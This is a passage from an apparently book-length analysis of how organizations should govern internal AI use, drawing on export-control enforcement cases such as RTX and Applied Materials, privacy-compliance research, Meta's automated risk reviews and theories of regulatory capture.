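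A release of technical data is also permanent, because the company can't take back what a foreign engineer has learned from it. One RTX employee repeatedly took a company laptop to Lebanon with data on three types of missile. The US government later examined copies of the files and concluded that the trips had harmed national security, according to Breaking Defense.

Export controls weaken the case for an otherwise good arrangement, in which departments start AI uses freely and the center can stop them later. Suppose a clinic's summarizing tool makes one serious error a week. If the center switches it off after four weeks, it prevents 48 of the year's 52 errors. But if a sensor laboratory uploads restricted design notes to a vendor that stores them abroad, switching the tool off after four weeks does not undo the transfers already made, so someone has to make the right decision before the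 first upload.

### How an item gets its label

That decision starts with classification. An exporter first checks whether the item is on the State Department's munitions list, which covers weapons and other sensitive military goods. If it isn't, the exporter checks the Commerce Department's list, which covers less sensitive military items and products with both civil and military uses. The order matters because State's rules are stricter and require a license for far more exports.

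A fighter jet is easy to classify, but a circuit board that could go into a fighter or an airliner is not. The State Department's rules cover many parts "specially designed" for military equipment but exempt some of them. One exemption applies if the part has the same function and performance, and an equivalent form and fit, as a part already in production for a product that isn't on the munitions list. An engineer will probably know whether such a part exists, while a lawyer is more likely to know what counts as equivalent.

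A simpler example, from the Commerce side, is Indiana University's shipments of fruit flies. Between 2017 and 2021, the university's Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center, which supplies laboratories around the world, sent out 42 shipments of flies carrying a gene for part of the toxin ricin. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US University Dodges Fine After Disclosing Export Violations to BIS* (2024), the flies came under control number 1C353, which covers certain genetically modified organisms. Commerce restricts these because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and its country chart required a license for all 16 destinations, but the university never applied for one. The flies were worth about $580 in total, and the maximum fines could have exceeded $15 million.

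A biologist could have correctly judged the flies harmless and still not known that exporting them required a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, accepted in its settlement announcement that the flies had never endangered public health (BIS 2024). The license requirement depended on where a gene sequence stood on a list, which experience with fruit flies does not reveal. The local knowledge that Hayek valued is therefore of limited use in determining how the law classifies something.

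If an item is misclassified, every later check can work properly and still let it through. When a military drawing is labeled civilian, the IT department gives foreign employees access to it and the purchasing department sends it to foreign suppliers, because the label permits both. A wrong label can also leave too few records to trace its effects. RTX admitted that in several cases it had kept incomplete records because staff had applied Commerce's rules to military items, and the State Department noted that there might be further undisclosed violations. A wrong triage label on an AI use case can have much the same effects.

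### RTX and the company it bought

RTX's settlement covered 750 violations and included a $200 million penalty, according to *U.S. Department of State Concludes $200 Million Settlement Resolving Export Violations* (2024). RTX had voluntarily disclosed all of them, in filings that the State Department gave 113 case numbers. Most of the violations resulted from classification errors at Rockwell Collins, a maker of aircraft electronics. United Technologies bought Rockwell Collins in 2018 and merged with Raytheon in 2020 to form RTX.

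In a charging letter quoted in Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *RTX*, the State Department blamed a "general misunderstanding" of the "specially designed" test for alleged violations at Rockwell Collins, where staff treated military parts as commercial ones. According to the legal news site JD Supra, staff then sent technical data to companies in China to buy about 45 types of printed wiring board from them. The boards went into aircraft including Air Force One, the B-52 bomber and the F-16 fighter, and customers learned where they came from only months or years later. In another series of exports, staff relied on a 2015 memorandum about possible commercial uses for some radio circuit cards. Those uses never materialized, but the exports continued until 2023.

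An audit for consistency might have found little wrong at Rockwell Collins, since staff who share a misunderstanding tend to agree with one another. In the simple model, their error is mainly the shared bias *b*, while the ethics boards that disagreed about one study illustrated the scatter *s*. Comparing departments with each other reveals scatter, but to find a shared mistake, someone has to compare their answers with the correct one.

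The State Department suspended half of the penalty on condition that RTX spent the $100 million on approved compliance measures within three years. RTX also had to appoint an official to oversee the agreement, and for at least the first two years that official had to come from outside the company. The official reports to the chief executive or an agreed substitute and can take any export problem directly to the chief executive, the State Department or both.

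For a company that grows by acquisition, the most useful term requires RTX to extend the measures to any newly bought business that handles military exports. It must do so within six months of the purchase unless the department grants an exception. If United Technologies had done this thoroughly after buying Rockwell Collins in 2018, the measures would have covered Rockwell Collins's classifications by some point in 2019. JD Supra's *DDTC Fines Precision Castparts Corp. $3 Million for AECA and ITAR Violations* reports that Precision Castparts, a metal parts maker, accepted a similar duty for future acquisitions in its $3 million settlement.

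However, the agreement does not move classification to headquarters. It requires adequate compliance staff in the subsidiaries, divisions and facilities, and support from the legal department in every division, so that the company applies the law consistently. RTX must track export requests in an automated system throughout the relevant businesses. It also had 15 months to verify the classification of every military item its divisions make, under the appointed official's supervision. This arrangement, in which local staff work to central minimum requirements and are checked centrally, is closer to shared control than to a central office that decides every case.

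An older finding about Raytheon is better evidence of what a central office can add. In 2013, the State Department charged the company with mismanaging its export authorizations. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter reports the department's complaint that Raytheon had described remedies for one unit without requiring any in others that might have had the same problem. A unit that discovers its own mistake has little reason to look for it elsewhere, and usually no authority to do so. Suppose ten units share an error and each has a 20% chance per year of noticing it on its own. After the first unit finds it, each of the others will take another five years on average. A central office that sends out a notice and checks the replies could reduce that to weeks.

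For AI, this would mean that when one clinic finds that its summarizing tool omits allergies, somebody is responsible for asking every other clinic that uses the tool to test for the same fault. The clinics would not need central approval for anything else.

### Warned in 2012, charged again in 2024

Critics of central control can also cite the RTX case. In 2012, the State Department charged United Technologies with failing to classify military items correctly. Six years later, the company bought Rockwell Collins, which was making the same kind of mistake. *RTX Settles Huge Export Controls Mess*, a post on the compliance officers' blog Radical Compliance, reasonably asks how United Technologies could have missed the problem when it checked Rockwell Collins before the purchase. Both parent companies had completed earlier agreements with the department, United Technologies in 2016 and Raytheon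 in 2018, and similar violations followed.

Some errors went uncorrected for years under the new owner. Staff misclassified data on a part of the F-22 fighter's display in 2018, and in January 2023 the company released the data to Chinese employees in Shanghai. The State Department found that all of RTX's affiliates, not only Rockwell Collins, had committed a substantial number of violations.

Several failures happened in central functions or in the guidance given to engineers. Until 2017, United Technologies' written instructions did not explain how to apply the release for parts with a civil equivalent. Raytheon's engineers had no specific guidance on "specially designed" hardware until May 2018. In one case, trade compliance leaders in Raytheon's missile business and at corporate level knew that the business was misapplying the release and did not do enough about it. RTX also declined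 to review nearly 700 expired licenses for past violations, citing the low risk and the time it would take.

Travel monitoring was no better. The employee who visited Lebanon left it off his itinerary before two trips. He added it afterwards, as "Luban" for one trip and "Liban" for the other, and the compliance team didn't notice. A drop-down list of countries would probably have helped. When another employee connected a work laptop in St. Petersburg, the cybersecurity team received an alert but dismissed it because a new security tool was producing many false alarms. His access stayed open for nine more days.

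Central authority without checking seems to have prevented few of these errors. A central office has to check the labels, and a small random sample finds errors slowly. If auditors check a random fifth of all labels each year, a particular wrong label has a 41% chance of going undetected for four years, compared with 6% if they check half. Auditors would find errors faster by starting with the labels that staff reuse most, or by asking each unit how it applies the hardest test and checking that reasoning once.

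But the central programs did help. The State Department credited RTX's investment in compliance staff and monitoring as "critical in identifying and remedying the violations". Many of the errors also began at Rockwell Collins before United Technologies had any authority over it. The central programs seem to have been poor at preventing errors and rather better at finding them, though often years late.

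### When the central office itself is wrong

The chip equipment maker Applied Materials paid a larger penalty than RTX, and its compliance staff were among those responsible. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes an experienced exporter that had a compliance program and had submitted more than 1,100 license applications. One of its big customers was SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. In spring 2020, the company's Global Trade Group began discussing a plan to move some production of certain machines from Massachusetts to South Korea, in case the U.S. government restricted sales to SMIC.

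In September 2020, BIS told Applied Materials that it needed a license to send SMIC certain items, including these machines. The company applied for licenses to ship directly from Massachusetts but sought none for shipments through Korea. Meanwhile, it rushed the Korean route into operation, partly because it feared losing business to foreign competitors, and sent 54 machines' worth of equipment that way between March 2021 and June 2022.

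The company apparently reasoned that work done in Korea meant the machines were no longer American products. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* reports that BIS rejected this because the test, "substantial transformation", belongs to customs law and does not appear in Commerce's export rules. Applied Materials (2026) described the problem as a misunderstanding of whether the rules applied. The penalty was about $252 million, twice the value of the equipment and the most the law allowed. BIS added that the responsible compliance employees and senior executives no longer work at the company.

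All 54 shipments relied on a single mistaken legal theory. If separate offices had made the decisions, one could have objected, though they might all have wanted the sales and done no better. Exporters can ask the government for a formal opinion when the law is unclear, which would have been a small precaution for equipment worth $126 million. A university's AI office has no such outside authority to consult about rules the university wrote itself, but it could ask a lawyer from outside the office to review any interpretation that many departments will rely on.

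Coastal PVA, a much smaller equipment company, also sold to SMIC's subsidiaries without licenses. BIS alleged that Coastal had no formal export procedures or did not know that it needed licenses, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles with Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026). BIS suspended the $1.7 million penalty because Coastal could not afford to pay. Violations therefore occurred both under an elaborate central program and with little or no program, and we can't tell from these two cases which is more likely.

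Before anyone at the sensor laboratory uploads anything, the engineers should describe what the notes contain, and the export-control officer should decide which list they fall under. Once both have approved a category of document, the laboratory could upload similar ones without asking again, as long as somebody occasionally checks that they are similar.

### Nine universities and a great many flies

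Universities can also lose an exemption that covers much of their work, the one for "fundamental research", which scientists are free to publish. A laboratory can work for years without needing a license and then accept a contract that restricts publication, which ends the exemption for that project.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2020) compared the policies of nine universities with guidelines from State and Commerce. All nine fully or partly followed the guidelines on management commitment, and all nine fully followed them on keeping records and reporting violations. But four did not assess their risks, four had no complete internal audit, four had no compliance manual, and two gave no formal training. At three of the four universities without a complete audit, the export-control officer reviewed some of the processes, but no separate audit group did.

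As at RTX, leaders had declared their support for compliance more consistently than anyone had tested whether staff complied. The two universities that spent least on research had the most gaps, which may reflect economies of scale like those of the ethics boards. GAO did not choose the nine universities to represent all universities, and it assessed what officials told it without testing whether staff followed the policies.

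All nine universities had one sensible way to triage research. Researchers had to send their proposals to an office that handles grants and contracts, where staff flagged any that might involve export controls for an expert to examine. Researchers cooperate because they want the funding. A university could add a question about AI to the proposal form, but it would miss AI uses that need no grant, just as staff who read proposals may never see what a laboratory mails.

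BIS gave no reason for Indiana University's failure to seek licenses, but the volume of mail probably contributed. Some years earlier, Pincock reported in *The flies are in the mail* that the center sent tens of thousands of fly cultures overseas annually. At 20,000 cultures a year, the 42 shipments would be about one in 1,900 over four years, though this is a rough estimate because one shipment can contain several cultures.

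Someone who knew the control list could have marked the strains in the center's catalogue that carried the ricin gene, and the university's ordering system could then have held any foreign order for them. No compliance officer would have had to inspect every package, which would have been impractical. An organization could do the same for AI by deciding once which kinds of data may go into which tools and building those rules into the tools, so that nobody has to approve each prompt.

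Indiana University paid no fine because it had disclosed the shipments and cooperated, but BIS required it to train its administrators and put it on probation for a year, during which it could have lost some of its export privileges for another violation. The university also had to give two presentations on the case, one to directors of similar stock centers and one to export-control staff from other universities. Raytheon had not alerted others who might be making the same mistake in this way. Princeton University had earlier paid $54,000 for 37 unlicensed exports of strains of an animal pathogen, and had to carry out one internal and one external audit (BIS's *Princeton University Resolves Allegations of Export Law Violations with Administrative Settlement* (2021)).

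BIS's *Trends in Voluntary Self-Disclosures Related to Academia* (2024) summarizes ten years of cases that universities reported themselves. At least a dozen involved biological or chemical samples, at least nine involved exports to organizations on a restricted list, and at least nine more involved the release of controlled technology to foreign employees or students. BIS mostly blamed confusion about the rules, poor training and weak internal controls. Some universities had checked a customer when the order arrived but not again before shipping, by which time the government might have updated its list. AI vendors' terms also change, so a check made at the time of purchase can go out of date.

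Many of these people evidently did not know that they needed to ask about export controls, so neither delegating the decision to them nor having a central office wait for them to apply would have helped. Universities responded with training, better tracking and, in some cases, new compliance offices and more staff. BIS does not report whether violations fell afterwards, so the new offices are evidence only of what universities thought they lacked, and perhaps of what they expected a regulator to like.

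The government has also struggled with consistency. Universities complained to GAO that Defense Department officials disagreed about what counts as fundamental research. The program officers, who oversee the research, know the projects best, but the contracting officers have the authority to certify that a project is exempt and can add restrictions later. The department had issued clarifying memoranda in 2008 and 2010, but it did not require either group to take export-control training. It finished new guidance in August 2025, but GAO found that by March 2026 the department had still not taken steps to distribute it to the relevant officials.

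### Who gets into the record

Enforcement cases are a biased sample of export decisions because companies that classified everything correctly don't appear in them. The cases show how an error spread through an organization, but not how often organizations with different arrangements make errors.

The bias may make effective central offices look worse. Suppose one company has a strong central compliance program, makes 100 errors and finds 60 of them. Another leaves compliance to its divisions, makes 200 errors and finds 20. If both report everything they find, the government will have 60 violations on file for the first company and 20 for the second, although the second made twice as many errors.

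Self-reporting is common enough to make this a serious problem. RTX, Indiana University and Princeton all reported themselves, and so did the companies in several of the 2026 settlements:

- GE Aerospace disclosed 116 violations over six years, including the transfer of data on a military jet engine to a Chinese supplier, and agreed to pay $36 million, according to Lexology's *GE Aerospace to pay $36m for alleged US export breaches* (2026).
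- BAE Systems' US subsidiary also agreed to pay $36 million, over 104 charges. They included 38 unauthorized exports of technical data to China, as Global Sanctions' *BAE Systems’ US subsidiary agrees $36 million ITAR settlement* (2026) reports.
- Teledyne FLIR, which makes thermal cameras, disclosed 19 alleged violations and paid $1 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports* (2026).

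Regulators also choose which cases to pursue and publish. The GE settlement in April 2026 was the State Department's first public one since 2024, so its published cases from these years involve only a few large companies. Large companies are bound to have more violations than small ones because they export more. RTX's 750 violations could reflect a high error rate or a fairly low one, depending on how many exports and classifications its staff handled correctly, a number the settlement documents don't include.

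A better comparison would have the same auditor recheck a random sample of classifications in units with different arrangements and count the errors. RTX's review of all the military items its divisions make, due by the end of November 2025, could have provided something close to this. The share of items each division misclassified would be more informative than the total number of violations, but the agreement does not require RTX or the State Department to publish those shares.

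## Local knowledge: evidence from privacy compliance

Privacy compliance is a better test than export classification of the argument that people close to the work should decide. Whether a use of personal data is lawful and fair often depends on what a department does with the data and why. A specialist with a good technical description can look up an export classification on a list, but can't look up whether a clinic's patients expect it to send their notes to an AI tool.

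Two sets of interviews led to very different conclusions about how companies use such local knowledge. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who study law and information at Berkeley, spoke mainly to privacy executives. They credited strong central officers working with privacy staff in business units. Ari Waldman, a law professor and sociologist, spoke to engineers and found that little of this work reached the products they designed.

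### What the privacy officers described

The management scholar H. Jeff Smith reported in 1994 that few of the seven US companies he studied paid any attention to privacy, and none spent much on it. Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) describes interviews with chief privacy officers whose peers considered them leaders in the field. The interviews covered nine companies, according to Mondaq's *Minding the Gap*. For their later book on the United States and four European countries, Bamberger and Mulligan conducted "scores of interviews" with privacy officers, engineers, lawyers, advocates and regulators, according to IAPP's *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'*.

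The American officers treated the law as a minimum. They described themselves as stewards of customers' data and tried to work out what customers would expect, even where no statute applied. *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman, 2018) summarizes their advice that the privacy chief should have access to the chief executive and the board, and that business units should share responsibility for privacy. Most of those interviewed said that senior executives in the units had primary responsibility. Some companies also placed privacy staff in the units who reported to both the unit's executive and the privacy chief. These staff could notice a problem while engineers still had time to change the design.

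US privacy law had remained patchy since 1994, so the officers attributed the improvement to other pressures. These included state laws that made companies disclose data breaches, attention from advocates and journalists, and enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Smith had blamed the law's vagueness for companies' neglect of privacy, whereas Bamberger and Mulligan thought some vagueness gave good officers room to use their judgment. Both explanations are plausible if vague law works well only when companies expect bad judgment to hurt them.

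The European interviews offer some support for leaving room for judgment. German privacy officers had a broad, user-centered view of privacy much like the Americans'. But in France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, companies tended toward compliance processes instead of building privacy into their work, according to the publisher's summary of Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). A central AI office that writes forty detailed requirements might get the same result. However, the countries also differ in many other ways, and Bamberger and Mulligan called their first lessons from the three countries tentative in *Privacy in Europe* (2013).

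### What the engineers described

Over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, Waldman interviewed nearly 80 technologists, along with 14 lawyers at private firms. The 2018 article draws on 40 of these interviews, mostly about high-technology companies. About a third of the interviewees came through referrals from earlier ones, and he approached others at conferences. He doesn't claim that his interviewees represent all engineers.

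Many of the engineers thought of privacy as telling users what happens to their data, or as encryption. Eleven recalled their employers discussing privacy only when the engineers were hired, in one case in a five-minute talk. Several had never met a privacy specialist at work. One engineer said the team decided privacy questions by its "best intuition". Several in-house lawyers said they waited for designers to approach them, which fails when designers don't recognize that they have a legal question.

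Google set up a privacy team in 2010 and was supposed to include its specialists in design work. But several former employees told Waldman that the team was mostly concerned with security and had little to do with engineers until a product was nearly finished. One remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead."

Privacy is a vague idea, and the officers took it to mean keeping customers' trust, while many engineers took it to mean keeping hackers out. Encryption can stop an outsider from reading a customer's messages, but the company can still use them in ways the customer would hate. Similarly, the university's IT office might check an AI vendor's security and the personnel office might check its contract, without anyone testing how the tool ranks older applicants.

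Waldman also found that design teams at a large financial services firm worked differently. They included a risk and security specialist, a manager from outside engineering and somebody with a finance background. The finance colleague explained how people like him used the product, how fast they worked and how cluttered their desks were, and the engineers changed the design. This is good evidence that engineers will learn from someone who sits in their meetings, but weaker evidence about privacy, because the specialist dealt with security and the changes concerned the product's usefulness.

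Waldman extended the research over nearly four years for *Industry Unbound* (2021). According to Jotwell, a journal of legal book reviews, he conducted 125 interviews and sat in on product design meetings. He also read confidential company documents. The book is more pessimistic than the article. Waldman argues that companies limit what well-meaning privacy staff can do and turn their work toward collecting more data. *Plus ça change*, in New Rambler Review, summarizes his argument that checklists and impact assessments often produce a record of compliance without much protection.

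The privacy scholar Daniel Solove, who interviewed Waldman for the TeachPrivacy blog, accepts much of the criticism but believes privacy programs are generally good. The interviews can't settle that disagreement because they don't show what the same products would have looked like without privacy staff.

### How much depends on whom you ask

Some of the conflict could arise even if everybody told the truth. For example, a business unit might have 200 engineers in 25 teams of eight, and one privacy specialist who can work closely with five teams. The chief privacy officer could then say that the unit has its own specialist, while 160 engineers could say that they have never worked with one.

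The choice of companies probably widened the gap. Bamberger and Mulligan looked for leaders in the field, so their American companies should have had better programs than most. Waldman's sample included start-ups where hardly anyone thought about privacy. The interviews also took place at different times, with the first American ones before 2011. Privacy chiefs have a reason to describe the program as it is supposed to work, and engineers may forget a training session from years ago.

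But the difference in who was interviewed does not fully explain the disagreement. Bamberger and Mulligan spoke to some engineers for the later book, though Waldman describes their research as focused mainly on privacy chiefs and executives. The former Google employees also contradicted the company's account of a particular team.

The engineers Waldman interviewed also gave different accounts from one another. At one large technology company where executives took privacy seriously, engineers described delaying or canceling launches that did not meet its privacy standards, while at another where executives did not, engineers struggled to say what privacy meant. Engineers whose employers had been through a strict regulatory order could also give more specific examples of how they protected privacy than those whose employers had only paid a fine or hired a person or two. Because these engineers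 had similar jobs, the differences between their companies can't come from interviewing executives in one study and engineers in the other.

Together the two studies make a reasonable case for placing specialists in departments, provided that there are enough of them and senior managers will delay a launch on their advice. They also show that a program head's account is poor evidence that this is happening. A university could find out with less effort than either study took by asking its central AI office which departments have a trained AI lead, then asking thirty randomly chosen staff in each department whether they have consulted that person in the past six months.

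### Who writes a privacy impact assessment

Privacy impact assessments are supposed to combine a department's knowledge of its work with specialists' knowledge of privacy. EPIC's *Privacy Impact Assessments* lists three situations in particular where EU law requires an assessment. The first is automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The second is large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records, and the third is large-scale monitoring of public places. In the EU, the university's tool for ranking job applicants would probably need an assessment for the first reason, and the hospital's AI discharge summaries for the second.

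The law makes the organization responsible for the assessment and requires it to seek advice from its data protection officer (DPO), if it has one. Typically, the center supplies a template and a threshold for when to use it, the department describes what it does with the data, and the DPO comments.

| Step | Who usually does it | What recruiters could add about the ranking tool | How their knowledge can go missing |
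|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the threshold | Department, using the center's test | They rarely overrule the ranking | The test exempts any tool with "a human in the loop" |
| Describe the use | Department | They read only the top 20 applications | The template has questions about data storage but none about how staff use the results |
| Assess the risks | Department, with central help | Career breaks often push good applicants down | Somebody copies the risks from an earlier assessment |
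| Advise | DPO | Which of the proposed checks they would skip on a busy day | The DPO reads the form but never talks to a recruiter |
| Choose safeguards | Department's managers | They could read a random sample of low-ranked applications | The university has already signed the contract |

If the threshold exempts the tool, none of the later steps happens. An honest department can also leave out the important fact, because a recruiter who always reads the top 20 applications may not think to mention it. A central reviewer could learn it by watching a recruiter work for an hour, and even the best template is unlikely to replace that observation.

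Rejected applicants may also know things that recruiters don't, such as a career break the software could misread, but nobody shows them the form. EU law requires the organization to seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate", which gives it a good deal of discretion. The university could ask a few recent applicants, or a group that represents older workers, what they want the assessment to check.

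American federal agencies have a similar duty. When the GAO reviewed how they carry it out, agencies and privacy experts said that some assessments begin too late to affect decisions about the program. Privacy offices do not always know about every system that holds personal data, and some can't hold staff accountable for failing to write an assessment. A better form would not fix these problems, because the central office needs to hear about a system before anyone buys it, and someone senior has to be willing to delay the purchase.

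### Two departments and one kind of chip

In the mid-2000s, two US departments considered putting radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips, which a machine can read without touching them, into travel documents. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) examines how each department assessed the chips. The comparison is unusually direct because the basic technology was the same. Both departments also worked under the same law and the same guidance, which was to identify threats to privacy, consider alternatives and explain their final choice.

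The State Department wanted to put an RFID chip holding the owner's photograph and personal details in every new passport. Its published privacy assessment had seven paragraphs and never mentioned RFID. Staff had discussed as early as January 2003 the danger that strangers might secretly read the chips, but the department did not request tests until February 2005, months after completing the assessment. That same month it proposed leaving the data unencrypted, because the same information was printed in the passport. This reasoning overlooked the difference between showing a passport to an official and carrying one that a stranger can read from a distance. After criticism, the department added encryption, a locking code and shielding in the cover, and the passports came out a year late.

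The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted to put chips in the forms that foreign visitors carried, to record when they left the country. The guidance did not require assessments for systems that covered only foreigners, but DHS wrote two, of eight and 33 pages, that set out the system's design, the threats and a remedy for each threat. The chip would carry only a number, and the personal details would stay in a database. DHS also consulted privacy and immigration groups and changed the design and later assessments in response.

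DHS had a chief privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, who reported directly to the head of the department. She had hired lawyers, technologists and other specialists and placed some of them in the operating units. At the State Department, the assistant secretary responsible for privacy also ran general administration. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute much of the difference to Kelly's standing and independence, her staff's varied skills and their presence in the units. They also credit an outside advisory committee that she helped create.

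The case supports combining a strong center with specialists in the units, but DHS's wider record was poor. For 2006, it reported lacking a compliant assessment for 76% of the systems that needed one, compared with 16% across the government. Its privacy office may have concentrated on the most prominent programs, or it may have inherited a backlog from the agencies that Congress had merged to create the department. The State Department reported assessments for 151% of its covered systems, so the official percentages are unreliable for comparing the two departments. A central AI office should still take the 76% seriously, because its specialists could do excellent work on the hospital's discharge summaries while dozens of smaller uses remain unreviewed.

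DHS abandoned the chips in 2007 because they could not reliably show that the visitor who left was the one who had arrived. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the assessments, and the outside scrutiny that followed, greatly helped expose this flaw. If they are right, the process also saved DHS from buying a system that didn't work. But Bamberger and Mulligan studied only two programs, and DHS was a new department without settled habits, which probably made it easier for a new privacy officer to gain influence.

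### Meta gives product teams more of the decision

Meta, by contrast, began moving authority away from specialist reviewers in 2025. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that internal documents described a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's risk assessments for new features and updates. Previously, risk assessors, almost all of them human, had to approve an update before product teams could release it to billions of users.

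Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the risks and what the team must do about them, and the team verifies that it has met those requirements before launch. People still review some projects, including ones with new kinds of risk, but not by default. According to the documents, product teams decide when to ask for that review. A current employee said the rollout had sped up through April and May.

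Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and audited automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed. But the documents showed that it was considering automation in areas such as AI safety, risks to young people and the spread of falsehoods. Both accounts could be true if Meta counts minor changes in these areas as low-risk, though small changes can have large effects on a service with billions of users.

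Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, described the change as "empowering product teams". That is only partly accurate. The product team supplies the facts, checks its own compliance and can ask for a human reviewer, but the company's software decides what the team must do. Meta has delegated the triage and some of the checking while keeping a central, automated form of approval. (The software is also a case of internal AI use, so somebody at Meta has to decide who reviews the reviewer.)

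A product team usually knows best how its feature works, which helps it answer the questionnaire, but it may know much less about how the feature could hurt someone. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and that Meta does not mainly judge them on privacy. Meta does judge product teams on how quickly they launch. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

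New risks are the hardest for this process to handle. The form may have no question about a danger that nobody anticipated, in which case the product team has to recognize the danger itself and volunteer for a slower review. Meta could let someone with no stake in the launch date decide whether a project needs that review, or send a random share of projects to human reviewers regardless of the teams' answers.

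Automation could still improve the reviews people do. Katie Harbath, a former public policy manager at Facebook, said it could reduce duplicated effort, though she wanted people to check the system. Reviewers with 4,000 hours for 1,000 projects can spend four hours on each. If software handles 900 of the projects competently, the same reviewers can spend 40 hours on each of the remaining 100. This benefit depends on Meta keeping the reviewers and on the right 100 projects reaching them.

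Meta's plan left decisions about products and data in the European Union with its European headquarters in Ireland. The company could therefore compare the two processes by launching the same feature under both and counting the privacy problems found under each before launch and those users found afterwards. NPR's documents describe how the new process works but do not show whether it misses more problems than the old one.

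### What surveys show about privacy teams

In a 2025 survey by TrustArc, a privacy software company, 39% of organizations had centralized privacy teams, 34% used a hub-and-spoke arrangement and 26% were decentralized. The centralized teams scored five points above the overall average on TrustArc's privacy index. This is mild evidence for centralization at best. The index does not count breaches or fines, and TrustArc also attributes success to "purpose-built tools", which it sells. The centralized teams' scores may be higher because companies that spend more on privacy are more likely to create a central team.

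The IAPP, the association for privacy professionals, surveyed more than 700 members in 2022 and found "no golden model for the privacy office." IAPP (2022) divided each organization into three lines of defense, which are usually the units doing the work, the risk and compliance staff who oversee them, and internal audit. More than half of the organizations had spread the privacy office over at least two of these lines, and 37% over all three. These figures are several years old, but the IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report* (2025), which drew on a survey of more than 600 people, left the details of privacy teams to later publications.

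None of these surveys compares breaches or fines under different structures. A study of fines would have to be large because fines are rare. If 3% of companies with decentralized teams were fined in a year, compared with 2% of those with centralized teams, researchers would need about 3,800 companies of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. Breaches are more common, but more careful companies may report more of them, as with export violations.

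Organizations may have to decide based on budget before such evidence is available. In a 2026 survey by ISACA, half of respondents expected their privacy budget to shrink in the next year and only 22% expected it to grow. Privacy teams had already shrunk. A specialist in every department is expensive, but similar departments could share one, just as they could share a review board. For example, a university with forty departments and money for ten specialists could assign one of them to four clinics.

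## Capture of reviewers by those they review

A privacy or AI specialist who works inside a department can get to know it well, but the department's manager often decides whether that specialist gets a raise. This creates a risk of capture. In the simple model, capture is part of the departments' shared bias *b* or the center's bias *B*.

At the university, reviewers could be captured in three ways. The personnel office's AI reviewer may report to the personnel director, who wants the ranking tool. The central AI officer reports to the university's president, who may have promised the trustees rapid adoption. Both reviewers may have to rely on the vendor's own figures for how the tool treats older applicants. Moving the reviewer from the department to the center ends the dependence on the personnel director but creates one on the president, and it doesn't reduce any reliance on the vendor.

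### Why the personnel director comes to every meeting

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. One of his examples is the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. States set looser limits where farmers owned more trucks and where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances that trucks could not yet handle well.

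Stigler argued that capture happens because an industry gains a lot from a favorable rule, while each member of the public loses too little to fight it. The same can happen inside an organization. In the earlier example, the ranking tool saves the personnel office $100,000 a year but costs the rest of the university an expected $180,000. If 39 other departments share that loss equally, each loses about $4,600 a year. The personnel director will attend every meeting about the tool, and the other departments will probably send nobody.

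Captured reviewers can also make rules too strict. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to keep new competitors out, and noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a new major airline since 1938. An established AI vendor might similarly persuade a central office to require an expensive security certificate that the vendor already holds and its smaller rivals lack.

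### Capture or an honest disagreement?

Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but people now use his theory to explain almost any decision that favors an industry. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's weaknesses. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, propose a stricter test with three parts:

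- a definition of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- evidence that the industry deliberately acted to cause the move, effectively enough to explain an appreciable part of it.

The book's concluding chapter, Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, gives an example that fails the test. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, supported the decision. Later writers blamed existing stations that wanted to keep out competitors, but there is no evidence that the stations applied improper pressure.

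Suppose the personnel office's reviewer approves the ranking tool without testing it for age bias. This alone does not show capture, because the reviewer may honestly believe the available test is unreliable. The case for capture is much stronger if the university's policy called for the test, the same reviewer had insisted on it for similar tools, and the personnel director threatened not to renew the reviewer's contract.

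Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases. It is especially likely to miss what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which regulators sincerely adopt the industry's view. For example, a reviewer who spent ten years as a recruiter may believe, without any pressure, that faster hiring is good for everyone. Proof of intent is therefore a suitable standard for accusing somebody of capture, but an organization deciding whom its reviewers should report to can reasonably act on weaker evidence.

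Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, which makes regulation less useful, from strong capture, which makes it worse than having none. For example, if AI review prevents $500,000 of harm a year and costs $200,000 in staff time and delay, its net benefit is $300,000 a year. If capture lets $100,000 of that harm through, the net benefit is still $200,000, and the university should try to fix the review. If capture lets $400,000 through, review loses $100,000 a year, and the university should replace or drop it.

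### The fake device

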